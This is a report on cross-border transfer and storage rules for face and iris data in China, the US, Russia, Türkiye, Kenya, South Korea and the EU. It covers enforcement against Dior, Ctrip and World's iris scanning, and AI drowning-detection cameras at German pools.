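Pilot free-trade zones may publish a "negative list" of the data that needs an official route, and companies in the zone can export anything else without one. Shanghai introduced new measures for its list at the end of April 2026. The first company to file under them was the Asia-Pacific arm of Inditex, the Spanish group that owns Zara, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai streamlines outbound data transfer filing for multinationals* (2026). Its data exports cover orders, customer communications and the supply chain. 蕃新聞 reported that Anhui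 and Zhejiang had also issued lists by November. Each zone writes its own list, so a mall company with branches in two provinces may need an official route for face data in only one of them.

### Keeping face data on the device

The *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, also require face data to stay in the recognition device and forbid sending it out over the internet, unless a law provides otherwise or the person has given separate consent. They took effect on 1 June 2025.

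Consent can therefore allow face data to leave the device, but sending the data abroad still requires the official route. Some operators won't have consent to rely on. Like Article 26 of the privacy law, the measures require face recognition equipment in public places to serve public security. A stadium that scans its crowd on that ground hasn't asked each spectator for consent, so it must keep the data on the device unless another law allows the transfer.

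It isn't clear whether a server in the stadium's back office counts as part of the device. The ban covers only sending over the internet, which suggests that a closed local network is acceptable, but the storage rule refers to the device itself.

The measures also regulate how venues use the technology:

- An operator can't make face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would do the job, and must offer a convenient alternative to people who refuse.
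- Nobody may install the equipment in changing rooms, public baths or toilets.
- An operator that stores the faces of 100,000 people must file details with the provincial regulator within 30 working days. These include its purpose, the number of faces, its security measures and its impact assessment.

The measures don't apply to software that doesn't identify anyone, so a pool camera that detects motionless bodies isn't bound by the storage rule, though the general export rules still apply to its images. The measures also don't apply to research or algorithm training within China, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the American research centre that published the English translation, calls a loophole. A vendor that keeps visitors' faces to improve its software is exempt from the storage rule if it does the work in China, but it must still comply with the general privacy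 law.

### Chinese export cases

The published export cases concern customer records, not camera images, but the same rules apply to both. In May 2025, Dior's customers in China received text messages about a data leak. The leak exposed names, contact details, the value of purchases and shopping preferences, according to China Briefing's *How Did Dior Violate China’s Data Privacy Law?* The authorities investigated the brand's Shanghai company and announced a penalty on 9 September (Wang, 2025, *Dior punished over unapproved transfer of Chinese customer data*), but they didn't disclose the amount.

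The official notice, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, lists three violations. Dior's Shanghai company had sent customers' information to the French headquarters without an assessment, a standard contract or a certification. It had not properly informed customers or obtained their separate consent, and it had not protected the data with measures such as encryption. Even with every customer's consent, the company would still have needed an assessment, a standard contract or a certification.

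A company with official approval can still break the rules by sending more data than the approval covers. Luo (2026), in *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection*, describes three cases from Shanghai. In one, a hotel management company applied for an assessment of its online reservations. The regulator approved the transfer but rejected some data fields as unnecessary, and the company was fined for sending them anyway. In another, a property management company exported guests' accommodation and financial account details without any official route in place, yet it received only a warning and an order to correct the practice. Luo infers that regulators may consider it worse to ignore a refusal than never to have applied. That is plausible, but two cases can't establish it, since the volume of data or the company's cooperation may also have affected the penalties.

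In the third case, in June 2026, regulators fined a travel platform 10 million yuan (about $1.47 million) for not fully complying with its approval. DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026) identifies the platform as Ctrip and notes that regulators are pursuing domestic companies as well as foreign ones. The maximum fine for serious violations is 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

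The hotel case is the most relevant warning for venues. A venue may be in breach if the regulator has approved the export of face templates but not of the photographs they were made from, and a vendor's engineer abroad opens one of those photographs to investigate a false match.

In September 2026, besides the Chongqing case on capturing faces, the regulator published the case of a Shanghai technology company that had sent data to overseas data centres without an assessment. HexCode reports that since 2022 the company's Windows program had been collecting more data than it needed about users' devices and how long they used them. The company exported this data with the names, telephone numbers, dates of birth and passwords users gave when registering. It had to correct the practice and pay a fine of an unstated amount. Image-recognition software can send similar fault logs and account details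 to its maker, so a venue that keeps every picture in China may still be exporting its members' data.

### The American bulk-data rule

The United States has no general ban on sending personal data abroad, but since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted business deals that would give certain countries access to large amounts of sensitive data about people in the United States. The department's *Data Security Program* (2025), a set of questions and answers, lists the countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The rule counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China, although China's own data-export rules treat both as abroad. The rule was still in force in July 2026, according to *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

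The Justice Department's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025) applies to biometric data once a deal involves more than 1,000 "U.S. persons" within 12 months. Foreign tourists count as U.S. persons while they are in the country. The rule covers physical features used to recognise someone, including facial images and gait, "that are enrolled in a biometric system", and the templates the system creates.

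The photographs that season-ticket holders supply for a face-recognition gate clearly meet this definition. The template that a gate makes of a passing stranger's face probably does too. An ordinary recording that nobody uses for recognition probably doesn't, because the faces in it aren't enrolled in a recognition system.

Unlike many privacy laws, the Justice Department's final rule isn't limited to data that special technology has already processed. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), which explains the rule, rejects a request for that limit from one commenter on the draft, because a hostile country could otherwise acquire the raw pictures and process them itself. For similar reasons, encrypting or anonymising the data doesn't take it outside the rule.

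A deal falls under the rule if it gives one of the listed countries or a "covered person" access to the data. Covered persons include companies based in a listed country, foreign companies that are at least half owned by such companies, their foreign employees, and people who mainly live in a listed country. Nationality alone doesn't make someone a covered person, so a Chinese citizen living in Ohio normally isn't one.

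Supplying a cloud camera service counts as a vendor agreement, one of the four kinds of deal that the rule covers, if the supplier is a covered person and the images include enough biometric data. Access includes being able to view data through a cloud platform, even if no one does so. The rule prohibits selling or licensing the images to a covered person. A vendor agreement is "restricted", which means that it may go ahead only if the American customer meets security requirements set by the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The customer must also carry out due diligence and audits.

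A visitor's consent makes no difference under the Justice Department's rule. The department deliberately left out an exception for data sent at the person's own request, because it sees the same threat to national security in those transfers. A separate American law of 2024, which bars data brokers from selling sensitive data to foreign adversaries, does have such an exception.

### A stadium in Ohio

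Suppose a stadium in Ohio gets written consent from 15,000 season-ticket holders for face entry, and hires a company in Shenzhen to match the faces on the company's servers there. The deal is restricted despite the consent, because the vendor is a covered person, the number of ticket holders is well above 1,000, and the service is a vendor agreement. The stadium therefore has to meet CISA's requirements.

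Those requirements must prevent the vendor from obtaining data that is identifiable, unencrypted or easy to decrypt with commonly available technology. Cloud face matching inherently conflicts with them, because the vendor can't match faces that its server can't read. The Justice Department expects such conflicts to be rare, but accepts that they effectively prohibit the deal unless the department grants a specific licence.

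The result changes with the vendor's ownership and with where its staff are.

| Vendor | Does the rule restrict the stadium's deal? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A Shenzhen company with servers in Ohio and engineers who can log in from China | Yes, but it can proceed if the vendor can't get at readable faces | Being able to view the data counts as access |
| The American branch of a Chinese company | Yes | A branch is part of its parent |
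| An American subsidiary of a Chinese company, with all its staff and servers in the United States | Not normally | A company organised only under American law is a U.S. person, unless the department has designated it as a covered person |
| An Irish company, half owned by a Chinese one | Yes | Half ownership is enough |
| An independent Irish company that hires an engineer in China without the stadium's knowledge | No | The stadium has no deal with the engineer |

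The third vendor would itself have to comply if it let its Chinese parent see the images. So would an American vendor that let a research team at its Shanghai subsidiary use them. The rule's exemption for corporate groups covers administrative work such as payroll, but not research and development.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Authorization to conduct restricted transactions* gives an example like the last one in the table. The stadium generally doesn't have to investigate whom an independent foreign vendor employs, but in the example, the stadium neither knew about the engineer nor arranged the hiring to get round the rule. A stadium whose contract names a data centre in Shanghai would have trouble relying on the example.

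The rule has no exemption for contracts signed before it took effect. According to the *Data security program cheat sheet*, civil penalties can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

An AI photo attraction is less exposed because it normally enrols nobody in a biometric system. The rule also exempts expressive material such as photographs, but not merely functional data, and a picture of a spectator taken at a gate is much closer to functional data.

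### Russia's local databases and Türkiye's public bodies

Since September 2015, Russia has required companies that collect Russian citizens' personal data to record and store it in a database in Russia. An amendment in force since July 2025 expressly forbids using a foreign database for this step. Companies may still send a copy abroad afterwards if they follow the separate transfer rules, which include notifying the regulator, Roskomnadzor, in advance.

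A museum in Moscow could therefore store its members' face templates on a Russian server and then, with the right paperwork, send copies to a foreign vendor. It couldn't let the vendor's enrolment app save them directly to a server abroad, even if each member agreed. The duty concerns Russian citizens, but an operator can't tell from a camera image who is a citizen, so in practice it has to apply the duty to everybody. Fines for companies go up to 6 million roubles, or 18 million for a repeat offence. Roskomnadzor can also have a service blocked, as it did with LinkedIn in 2016.

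Türkiye's localisation rule applies mainly to the state and adds to the country's general transfer rules. Yazıcıoğlu, İslamoğlu Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, explain that a presidential decree requires public institutions to store critical data in the country, including biometric, population, health, communication and genetic data. Public institutions also can't keep their data in a cloud service unless it runs on their own private systems or belongs to a local provider under their control. Providers of critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport companies, must keep their main and backup systems in Türkiye too.

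A state museum in Ankara with a face-recognition gate would have to keep the face templates in Türkiye, even if visitors signed a consent form or the museum used a standard contract. A private theme park is normally outside the decree and could export such templates under a standard contract, if it had a lawful ground for making them. When a city hires a private company to run its pool, the contract should state which of them holds the data, because this may determine whether the decree applies.

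### Security, cost and protectionism

Governments defend these restrictions mainly on security grounds. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page says that foreign adversaries can use Americans' sensitive data for espionage, surveillance and the development of AI and military capabilities. Chinese officials say they are more concerned with harm to individuals. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a state newspaper, explained the face-recognition measures by saying that leaked face data can endanger people's safety and property, and even public security.

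These arguments are stronger for face data than for most other data, because people can't change their faces after a leak. Someone with the face templates from a stadium near a military base could look for the same people at an embassy or a border crossing. A spectator who consents to the export bears only part of that risk, so it is reasonable not to let consent decide whether the images can be sent.

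However, storing data locally doesn't stop foreigners from stealing it. In April 2026, the regulator in Zhejiang fined a technology company 50,000 yuan after hackers exploited a weak password on its server and took the data overseas, according to Luo. Local storage also makes it easier for the country's own authorities to demand the images, which may worry some visitors more than a foreign vendor does.

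The restrictions are costly for companies that work in several countries. 蕃新聞 reports that differences between national rules on localisation and export reviews are pushing companies to rebuild their systems in the region. A museum group with sites in three countries may have to pay for three sets of servers and support teams, and a small vendor may decide not to serve some of those countries. Companies raised similar concerns about the American rule. The Justice Department answered that it had weighed competitiveness against security, and rejected many of the complaints as exaggerated or unsupported.

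A rule looks most protectionist when it favours local suppliers more than its stated purpose requires. Türkiye's cloud rule excludes foreign providers from much public work even if they offer a data centre in the country. China's exemption for training algorithms applies only to work done within China, so a domestic developer can use images of faces on easier terms than a foreign one that wants to export them. There may also be security reasons for both rules, and the motive is hard to prove from the text.

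The American rule is harder to describe as protectionist, since a vendor from Ireland, Japan or Brazil can still compete. Its weakness is that it generally doesn't restrict deals between American companies. The Ohio stadium may not give images of its visitors' faces to the vendor in Shenzhen, but it can still sell them to a data broker in Texas under this rule. If the broker resells them to a foreign company outside the six listed countries, its only duties are to make the buyer promise not to pass them on to a listed country and to report any breach the broker learns of.

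## How regulators judged the World iris-scanning service

World, called Worldcoin until 2024, is a digital-identity service that scans people's faces and irises to check that each account belongs to a different person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and the American company Tools for Humanity develops it with a German sister company. Agents have scanned people in shopping malls, convenience stores and art galleries, and in most countries World has paid those people in its own cryptocurrency. Regulators on several continents have judged much the same device and consent form, so their rulings differ largely because their laws do. Regulators in Kenya and South Korea ruled partly on the export of the data, while those in Hong Kong, Spain, Bavaria and the Philippines acted on other grounds.

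### What the Orb captures and where the data went

The scanner, called the Orb, is a silver sphere about the size of a basketball. Its high-resolution cameras, which also record infrared light, photograph the face and irises. Software turns the iris pictures into an iris code, the iris equivalent of a face template. The system then compares the code with those of everyone who signed up earlier. If it finds no match, the person receives a World ID, which they can use to show online services that they are human.

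This is the same kind of search as looking for banned supporters at a stadium gate, and it works only if World keeps something computed from every iris it has scanned. If World deleted someone's code, that person could sign up again and get a second World ID, which is why deletion keeps coming up in World's disputes with regulators.

According to the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation* (2024), the company wrote in September 2023 that the iris codes were in the United States and the pictures of faces and irises were in Italy or South Africa, depending on which gave the faster connection at sign-up. The Worldcoin Foundation, registered in the Cayman Islands, held both. A single scan in a Nairobi mall could therefore send data to two other countries.

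A team from several Kenyan agencies concluded that the location of the data was uncertain. A marketing company that recruited people in malls told the court it had understood that the Orb stored nothing. A venue that rents floor space to an iris-scanning stand should ask the vendor in writing where the images go, because the agents at the stand may not know.

### Kenya

World launched publicly in Kenya in July 2023 and offered tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. More than 350,000 people registered within a week, according to *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The government suspended the scans in August.

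Kenya's regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, then found that people had not given free, specific and informed consent, and that the transfer of their data abroad "was unlawful as the consent was invalid" (quoted in JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations*, 2023). The companies had also not obtained the regulator's confirmation that appropriate safeguards were in place, which Kenyan law requires for sensitive data.

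Under that rule, consent is necessary but not sufficient for exporting biometric data. World's faulty consent made both the scan and the export unlawful, and even with valid consent, the export would have lacked confirmed safeguards. In its enforcement notice, the regulator ordered the companies to obtain explicit consent to the transfer and to stop their agents from operating people's phones during sign-up.

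The courts have since ruled twice. In January 2024 a judge ordered the companies to preserve all the data they had collected, and blamed the regulator for much of the trouble. The regulator had registered the German company on 15 September 2022, one day after the companies' lawyers told it that their clients would keep processing sensitive data despite its instruction to pause. The judge said that by the time the regulator cancelled the registration a year later, it could no longer reach the data.

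The High Court of Kenya gave the second ruling, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), on 5 May 2025. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates over constitutional rights, brought the case with four other organisations. None of them had been scanned, but the court let them sue in the public interest. A Kenyan venue could face a similar claim even if no visitor complains.

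The court used a different provision on transfers from the regulator. It read section 48 of the Data Protection Act as prohibiting transfers abroad unless the Commissioner has found that the destination protects data adequately, and it saw no evidence that World had met this condition. It spent only two short paragraphs on the point, so the judgment gives little guidance on what evidence would have been enough. Most of the judgment concerns consent, registration and the lack of an adequate impact assessment.

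The court ordered the companies to destroy the biometric data within seven days, under the Commissioner's supervision. It based the order on the unlawful collection of the data, not on its export. In a notice dated 20 January 2026, eight months after the court's deadline, the regulator confirmed that Tools for Humanity had deleted all the data, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The ban on further scanning applies only to scanning without an adequate impact assessment, without registration, or with consent that World has obtained by offering cryptocurrency.

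### South Korea

In South Korea, 93,463 people had installed World's app, of whom 29,991 had their irises scanned. In September 2024 the regulator, the PIPC, fined the Worldcoin Foundation 725 million won and Tools for Humanity 379 million won. Asia Business Daily's *Collection and Use of 'Sensitive Information' Iris Codes* (2024) reports that both had sent data, including iris codes, to Germany and other countries. They had not told people the destination countries, the recipients' names or the recipients' contact details, all of which Korean transfer law requires.

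The foundation had also not obtained the separate consent that sensitive data needs, had not properly explained why it collected iris codes or how long it would keep them, and offered no way to delete them. Its biometric consent form wasn't available in Korean until 22 March 2024, according to The Block's *South Korea fines Worldcoin and Tools For Humanity for data privacy violations*. Besides the transfer fault, the only fault reported against Tools for Humanity was a weak age check for children under 14. Its 379 million won fine is therefore probably the closest example in these cases of a fine for a transfer fault alone.

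The PIPC told both companies to give people the required information about transfers in future, but didn't order them to bring the data back or stop exporting it. So in Korea World could keep exporting the data once it told people and obtained the right consents, whereas in Kenya it would also have needed the regulator's confirmation. Tools for Humanity said it respected the result and had already fixed the weaknesses.

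### Hong Kong, Spain and Bavaria

Hong Kong has no data-transfer rule in force, but its regulator still reached the strictest practical result by ordering World's foundation in May 2024 to stop all scanning in the territory. Its officers had made ten covert visits to six scanning sites, then returned with court warrants. The Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data found in *The Operation of the Worldcoin Project in Hong Kong* that World had scanned 8,302 people.

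The main finding was that World collected more data than it needed. The Commissioner reasoned that an agent standing beside the Orb could already see that the participant was human. But World also wanted to check that each person signed up only once, and an agent can't tell whether someone has already signed up at another site. The other findings are harder to dispute. The consent form and privacy notice weren't available in Chinese, agents didn't explain the risks, and nobody checked ages. World would also keep face and iris images for up to ten years to train its AI models. The finding closest to a transfer issue was that World had not told people what kinds of recipient might receive their data.

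Spain was the first EU country to act. In March 2024 its regulator, the AEPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop collecting data and to keep what it already had (Spain in English, 2024). The AEPD had received complaints that World scanned minors, gave too little information and didn't let people withdraw their consent. The Bavarian regulator led the EU investigation because World's EU base is in Bavaria, but the GDPR lets other national regulators impose temporary measures in urgent cases. Tools for Humanity challenged the order, and the National High Court refused to lift it. The company then agreed to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or until the Bavarian review ended, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin calls truce with AEPD ahead of GDPR compliance decision*.

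The Bavarian regulator, the BayLDA, announced its decision in December 2024, after consulting the other European regulators concerned. BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) explains that it applies throughout Europe. In the full text, BayLDA (2025) reprimanded the foundation for keeping iris codes in a database as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It also ordered the foundation to:

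- delete the codes it had collected through its Munich subsidiary;
- obtain explicit consent for storing codes and comparing new ones with them;
- give people a way to have their codes deleted.

World had argued that it needed no consent because it had a legitimate interest in protecting online services from fraud, which it compared with biometric access control at secure buildings. It said a system based on consent would defeat the purpose of the World ID. Consent does make the service hard to run, since people who withdraw can return as if they were new, but this does not mean that the GDPR offers another exception for biometric data.

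None of the Bavarian orders concerns transfers, although some of the data was in the United States. The regulator limited the decision to matters it could assess conclusively at the time, so the absence of an order on transfers doesn't mean that they were lawful.

### Paying for consent

World launched in the Philippines in February 2025, and the National Privacy Commission soon began to investigate. In October 2025 the Commission announced an order telling Tools for Humanity to stop processing personal data there, because it found that the offer of money had unduly influenced people and undermined their consent. Brazil's regulator had taken a narrower approach in January 2025. It barred World from paying for iris scans but did not bar the scans themselves.

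The Kenyan court explained the objection most fully. It thought the tokens could be an "irresistible incentive" for people who knew little about data protection, and saw no evidence that World had explained the long-term risks. It called the offer an attempt to get around the spirit of the law by luring poor Kenyans. World replied that participation was voluntary and that it had not exchanged ordinary currency for data. The second point is weak, because people could sell the tokens.

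Payment can also attract intermediaries. DL News' *Sam Altman’s World pauses operations in Germany as company overhauls iris-scanning stations* describes organised groups in Berlin that paid refugees and homeless people cash to have their eyes scanned, then kept the more valuable tokens. The outlet estimates that one group may have earned tokens worth nearly $700,000 in two months. People scanned this way may have no interest in the service, but their consent records look the same as anyone else's.

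These rulings don't make every reward unlawful. In its guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board gives the example of a fashion retailer that offers personalised discounts to customers who let it collect their shopping preferences. Customers who withdraw consent go back to the ordinary discounts, and the Board regards the personalised discounts they lose as a permissible incentive. By that reasoning, a football club could probably offer a free drink to supporters who sign up for face entry, if those who decline can still get in at the same price and just as quickly. A reward worth several days' wages to some supporters would be much harder to defend.

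For its return to Spain in 2026, World planned to reward people with access to local or online services and digital subscriptions instead of tokens. This removes the token's speculative value and probably makes the offer less attractive to people who need cash. People would still receive something of value for a scan, so the operator would have to show that the reward isn't large enough to distort their choice.

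### Splitting the iris code

World's main reply to regulators is that it no longer holds iris codes. In May 2024 it replaced its database with a system that divides each code among several holders, who use secure multiparty computation to calculate a result together without any of them seeing the complete data.

In a simplified version, suppose one digit of a code is 7. The software draws two random digits, say 5 and 9, and chooses a third, 3, so that their sum, 17, ends in 7. It sends each digit to a different holder and deletes the original. The holder of the 5 learns nothing about the original digit, because the other two digits could make the sum end in any digit. When someone new looks into the Orb, the software splits the new code in the same way. The holders then jointly compare their pieces and learn whether the new code matches a stored one.

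If the pieces are anonymous, the GDPR and its transfer rules don't apply to them. If they are personal data, each new scan in Munich involves an export to a holder in California, and that export needs an adequacy decision or another legal route.

World argued in the Bavarian case that even a complete iris code isn't personal data, because it isn't linked to a name, nobody can make one from an ordinary photograph, and outsiders have neither the Orb nor the algorithm. World also denied that the codes were biometric data in the legal sense, because it used them to check that someone was a unique person, not to find out who they were. South Korea's regulator rejected a similar argument, noting that World takes the pictures directly from the person, that irises are unique and don't change, and that the codes were linked internally to each World ID.

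The BayLDA's position on the pieces of the iris codes has changed. In December 2024 it ordered the foundation to delete the pieces as well as the complete codes. At the time, one party to the system was the foundation's Munich subsidiary, which acted on the foundation's instructions. The foundation's contracts with the subsidiary and with Tools for Humanity set a penalty for putting the pieces together. The penalty made reassembly expensive, but companies working this closely together could still do it.

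By July 2025 the holders included the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg and the software company Nethermind. Michael Will, the BayLDA's president, told DL News that there is no personal information as long as nobody has all the pieces. He added, "As long as this is really enforceable and really guaranteed, we have anonymisation." He also said the regulator would ask outside scientists to evaluate the system. His office had not yet tested the design, so a vendor can't cite his interview comments as approval.

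Spain's regulator, the AEPD, was more sceptical. In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told it that the split system anonymises data once it leaves the Orb, and that the German company was now the sole controller for Spanish users. The AEPD replied in its *Advertencia* (2026), a formal warning issued that February, that the iris code seemed to fit the GDPR's definition of biometric data, because the Orb computes it from a physical feature and the system uses it to confirm that the person hasn't registered before. The AEPD also doubted that users fully controlled the data stored on their phones, since they could reach it only through the company's app. It wanted an impact assessment that considered an alternative without biometrics.

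PPC Land's *Spain's data regulator warns World's iris scan operator over GDPR risks* (2026) points out that a warning isn't a finding that the law was broken. The AEPD also did not directly dispute that the split system works. Its reasoning about capture is still persuasive, because the Orb has to photograph someone and compute a complete code before splitting it, and both steps need a legal basis even if the pieces are anonymous.

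The strongest argument against anonymity is probably that the service is meant to recognise an iris it has scanned before. The system may not hold the person's name, but EU law also counts singling someone out as a way of identifying them. World can answer that no single holder can do this, and that the holders together produce only a yes or no. Whether that is enough depends on how independent the holders are, and on whether the legal test applies to each holder separately or to the system as a whole.

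If a venue split its face templates among different holders, theft would do less damage and secret reuse would be harder. A face gate still would not be anonymous, because it has to match a face to a particular ticket or alert staff that a particular banned person has arrived.

### The state of the appeals

In December 2024, World appealed the Bavarian decision to the administrative court in Ansbach. According to Euronews (2024), it asked for clarity on whether its technology meets the EU's legal definition of anonymisation. In July 2025, Will expected the first hearing in about a year, but no report of a judgment had appeared by early December 2026. The European Data Protection Board has since issued guidelines on anonymisation (ADVANT Beiten, *Datenschutz-Ticker Juli 2026*, 2026). They don't bind the court, but it is likely to consider them.

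The BayLDA's deadlines start only when its decision becomes final, so World doesn't have to delete the codes or stop scanning while the appeal is pending. If World then ignored all the orders, the penalty payments set out in the decision would total €440,000. The regulator has also reserved the right to impose a separate fine.

World has nevertheless slowed in Europe. It paused its German scanning stations in 2025 while it updated them, and planned a flagship shop in Munich. It quietly resumed scanning in Portugal, which had also suspended the service in 2024. In Spain it postponed its Barcelona opening after the warning, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

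| Country | Main grounds | Remedy | Role of the transfer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Invalid consent, no adequate impact assessment, an unregistered foundation | Deletion of all biometric data, confirmed in January 2026 | A separate breach, according to both the regulator and the High Court |
| South Korea | No separate consent for iris codes, poor information, no way to delete | Fines of 725 million and 379 million won, and orders to correct the faults | A separate breach, because people didn't learn the country or the recipient |
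| Hong Kong | Excessive and unfair collection, ten-year storage | Order to stop scanning | None, since no transfer rule is in force |
| Spain | Complaints about minors, information and withdrawal in 2024; doubts about the impact assessment in 2026 | Temporary suspension, then a formal warning | None reported |
| Bavaria, for the EU | No explicit consent, no proper way to delete, plain-text storage | Reprimand, and orders to delete and to obtain consent, under appeal | None of the orders concerns transfers |
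| Philippines | Payment undermined consent | Order to stop | None reported |

### Paid volunteers and filmed crowds

World's participants walked up to a machine, installed an app and accepted terms. Visitors filmed by a mall's cameras do none of this, so the rulings on World don't apply equally to them.

The findings on information apply even more strongly to cameras. Regulators found that people who stood in front of the Orb, with an agent beside them, had not understood what they agreed to. A shopper who walks past a sign is told less and isn't asked to agree to anything. The findings on payment matter much less, because venues don't pay people to be filmed, but they are relevant to loyalty schemes and to discounts for signing up to face entry.

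Necessity is the ground that applies most directly to both. The Hong Kong Commissioner asked whether World needed the images at all, and the AEPD asked about an alternative without biometrics. As with the palm scans in Turkish gyms, an operator couldn't answer either question with a better consent form. Having few visitors doesn't protect an operator either. Hong Kong closed the service in a case involving 8,302 people, fewer than many football clubs admit on a match day.

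World's technical defence is weaker for faces than for irises, because an ordinary photograph is enough to make a face template. The Bavarian president's condition that nobody holds all the pieces is also hard to meet if the vendor keeps the video.

The Korean and Kenyan rulings on transfers are most useful for services that enrol people, such as face gates for season-ticket holders. These operators can name the recipient and country on a screen and record each person's answer. A mall in Nairobi that made a face template of every passer-by and matched it on a server abroad couldn't do that. Under the regulator's reading of Kenyan law, it would need each person's valid consent as well as confirmed safeguards, and a contract with the vendor could not replace that consent. Under the High Court's reading of section 48, even a pool that sends images abroad only to detect motionless swimmers, and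 so makes no templates, would need a finding that the destination protects the images adequately.

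## A worked example with a swimming pool's safety cameras

Lynxight, a system made by an Israeli company of the same name, watches swimming pools through cameras and alerts lifeguards when a swimmer seems to be in difficulty. It is a good test of the rules because it exists to save lives, films people in swimwear and can send images abroad. KölnBäder (2025), the company that runs Cologne's public pools, describes the system at the city's Stadionbad. Five cameras cover the sports pool and three the teaching pool. Software analyses how people move and should detect a danger within 30 seconds. It then alerts the lifeguards' smartwatches, which show roughly where the swimmer is.

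The Europabad in Karlsruhe also uses Lynxight. heise online's *Camera surveillance during outdoor pool season* reports that the system registered more than 1,000 events between February and the end of May. None required a lifeguard to intervene, and short dives caused most of them.

### What leaves the building

The software can analyse the images without sending them anywhere. Bäderland (2024), which runs Hamburg's pools, told swimmers that its AI system would run on a server at the pool, hold images for 15 seconds and upload nothing. It didn't name the system's vendor. Lynxight's vendor, however, also wants footage to check and improve its product.

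Lynxight's *Privacy Policy for the Training and Optimization of the System* describes this second use. The company collects short, silent clips of every event that triggers an alert, and of safety events that the system missed. Its staff inspect about 30 per cent of the clips to check detection quality and count false alarms. The company uses 0.1 per cent of those for training and testing. It keeps some clips for up to five years.

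If the same shares applied in Karlsruhe, the 1,000 alerts would work out as follows:

| Step | Calculation | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Lynxight collects the clip | Every alert | 1,000 |
| An employee watches it | 30% of 1,000 | 300 |
| Lynxight uses it for training or testing | 0.1% of 300 | 0.3 |

A result of 0.3 means that about one alert in 3,300 would be used for training, or roughly one clip a year at Karlsruhe's rate. The shares are presumably averages across many pools, so a pool where somebody nearly drowned might supply more. A bigger concern for swimmers than training is that the vendor's employees would have watched 300 clips from this one pool, or about 20 a week.

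Lynxight says that many clips show only a silhouette, but that a minority are sharp enough to identify someone when combined with other information. A pool often has that information, because staff could match each clip's date and time to turnstile records or school class timetables. Nobody can tell beforehand which clips will be sharp enough, so the operator should treat all of them as personal data.

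### The legal basis for the cameras

The pool does not rely on consent for the basic system, which makes no face templates. It needs another legal basis, which depends on who runs the pool.

The limited company Karlsruher Bädergesellschaft is responsible for the Europabad's website, according to its *Privacy policy*. Under the law of Baden-Württemberg, Karlsruhe's state, such a company generally follows the rules for private businesses if it competes in a market, even if a city owns it, as the state's data-protection regulator explains in LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Update kompakt* (2026). A leisure pool that competes with private ones could therefore rely on legitimate interests.

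A pool that a city runs directly needs a basis in public law to use AI cameras. In Baden-Württemberg, it has had one since the end of February 2026 under the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (2026), published in the Gesetzblatt für Baden-Württemberg. The act lets public bodies use AI cameras in publicly accessible places where this is necessary to protect life or limb and nothing indicates that the interests of the people filmed override it. In its invitation to a public question session, *Neues Landesdatenschutzgesetz, neue Regeln für die Videoüberwachung* (2026), the regulator, LfDI Baden-Württemberg, asked whether a city pool may use AI and warned that the act does not give blanket permission.

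Either way, the operator has to show that the cameras are necessary. KölnBäder says several thousand people a year get into emergencies in German pools. Most drownings happen elsewhere, though. Herrmann (2026), Bavaria's interior minister, said 84 people drowned in the state in 2025, most of them in lakes and rivers. A pool camera can't help there, but in a pool a lifeguard can reach someone within seconds of an alert.

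The Karlsruhe figures don't establish whether the system works in an emergency, because nobody may have been in danger during those months. Lifeguards checked more than 1,000 alerts that turned out to be harmless, and they may come to respond more slowly as a result. The Europabad's staff expect the system to improve with their feedback.

German regulators are more willing to accept the aim of preventing bathing accidents than the use of cameras to achieve it. Their joint guidance, *Orientierungshilfe zur Videoüberwachung in Schwimmbädern* (2019), gives swimmers special protection because they are lightly dressed, want to relax and are often children. It treats recording as unnecessary for preventing bathing accidents. Live viewing is acceptable only in exceptional cases, at spots that are demonstrably dangerous or hard to see, such as slides and diving towers. The general risk of being in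 water does not justify it.

Read strictly, this would rule out a system that films a whole pool and saves clips. But the guidance was written for people watching screens, and software can notice a motionless body that a lifeguard has missed. The new state law also accepts AI cameras for protecting life. An operator should still follow the guidance on evidence and document specific problems at its own pool, such as past rescues, blind spots or glare on the water.

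Bettina Gayk, the regulator in North Rhine-Westphalia, told operators that AI may supplement supervision but never replace it. Her counterpart in Baden-Württemberg, Tobias Keber, called the idea good but said that operators must check whether anyone later trains AI on the data, and in which country. Operators should also expect complaints, as Keber's office received 800 complaints and tips about cameras of all kinds in 2025, up from 442 the year before (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2026).

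### Who is responsible at each stage

Under the vendor's policy, the pool operator is the controller while the system monitors the water, and Lynxight Ltd. is the controller for training. The operator must also justify handing over the clips.

| Stage | Controller | Legal basis | Does a transfer take place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the water and alerting lifeguards | Pool operator | Legitimate interests, or state law for a public body | Not if the analysis and the support staff stay in the EU |
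| Giving clips to Lynxight | Pool operator | The operator needs one for this step too | Yes, to Israel |
| Inspecting clips and training on them | Lynxight Ltd. | Legitimate interests, according to its policy | Its staff in Israel can open some clips |
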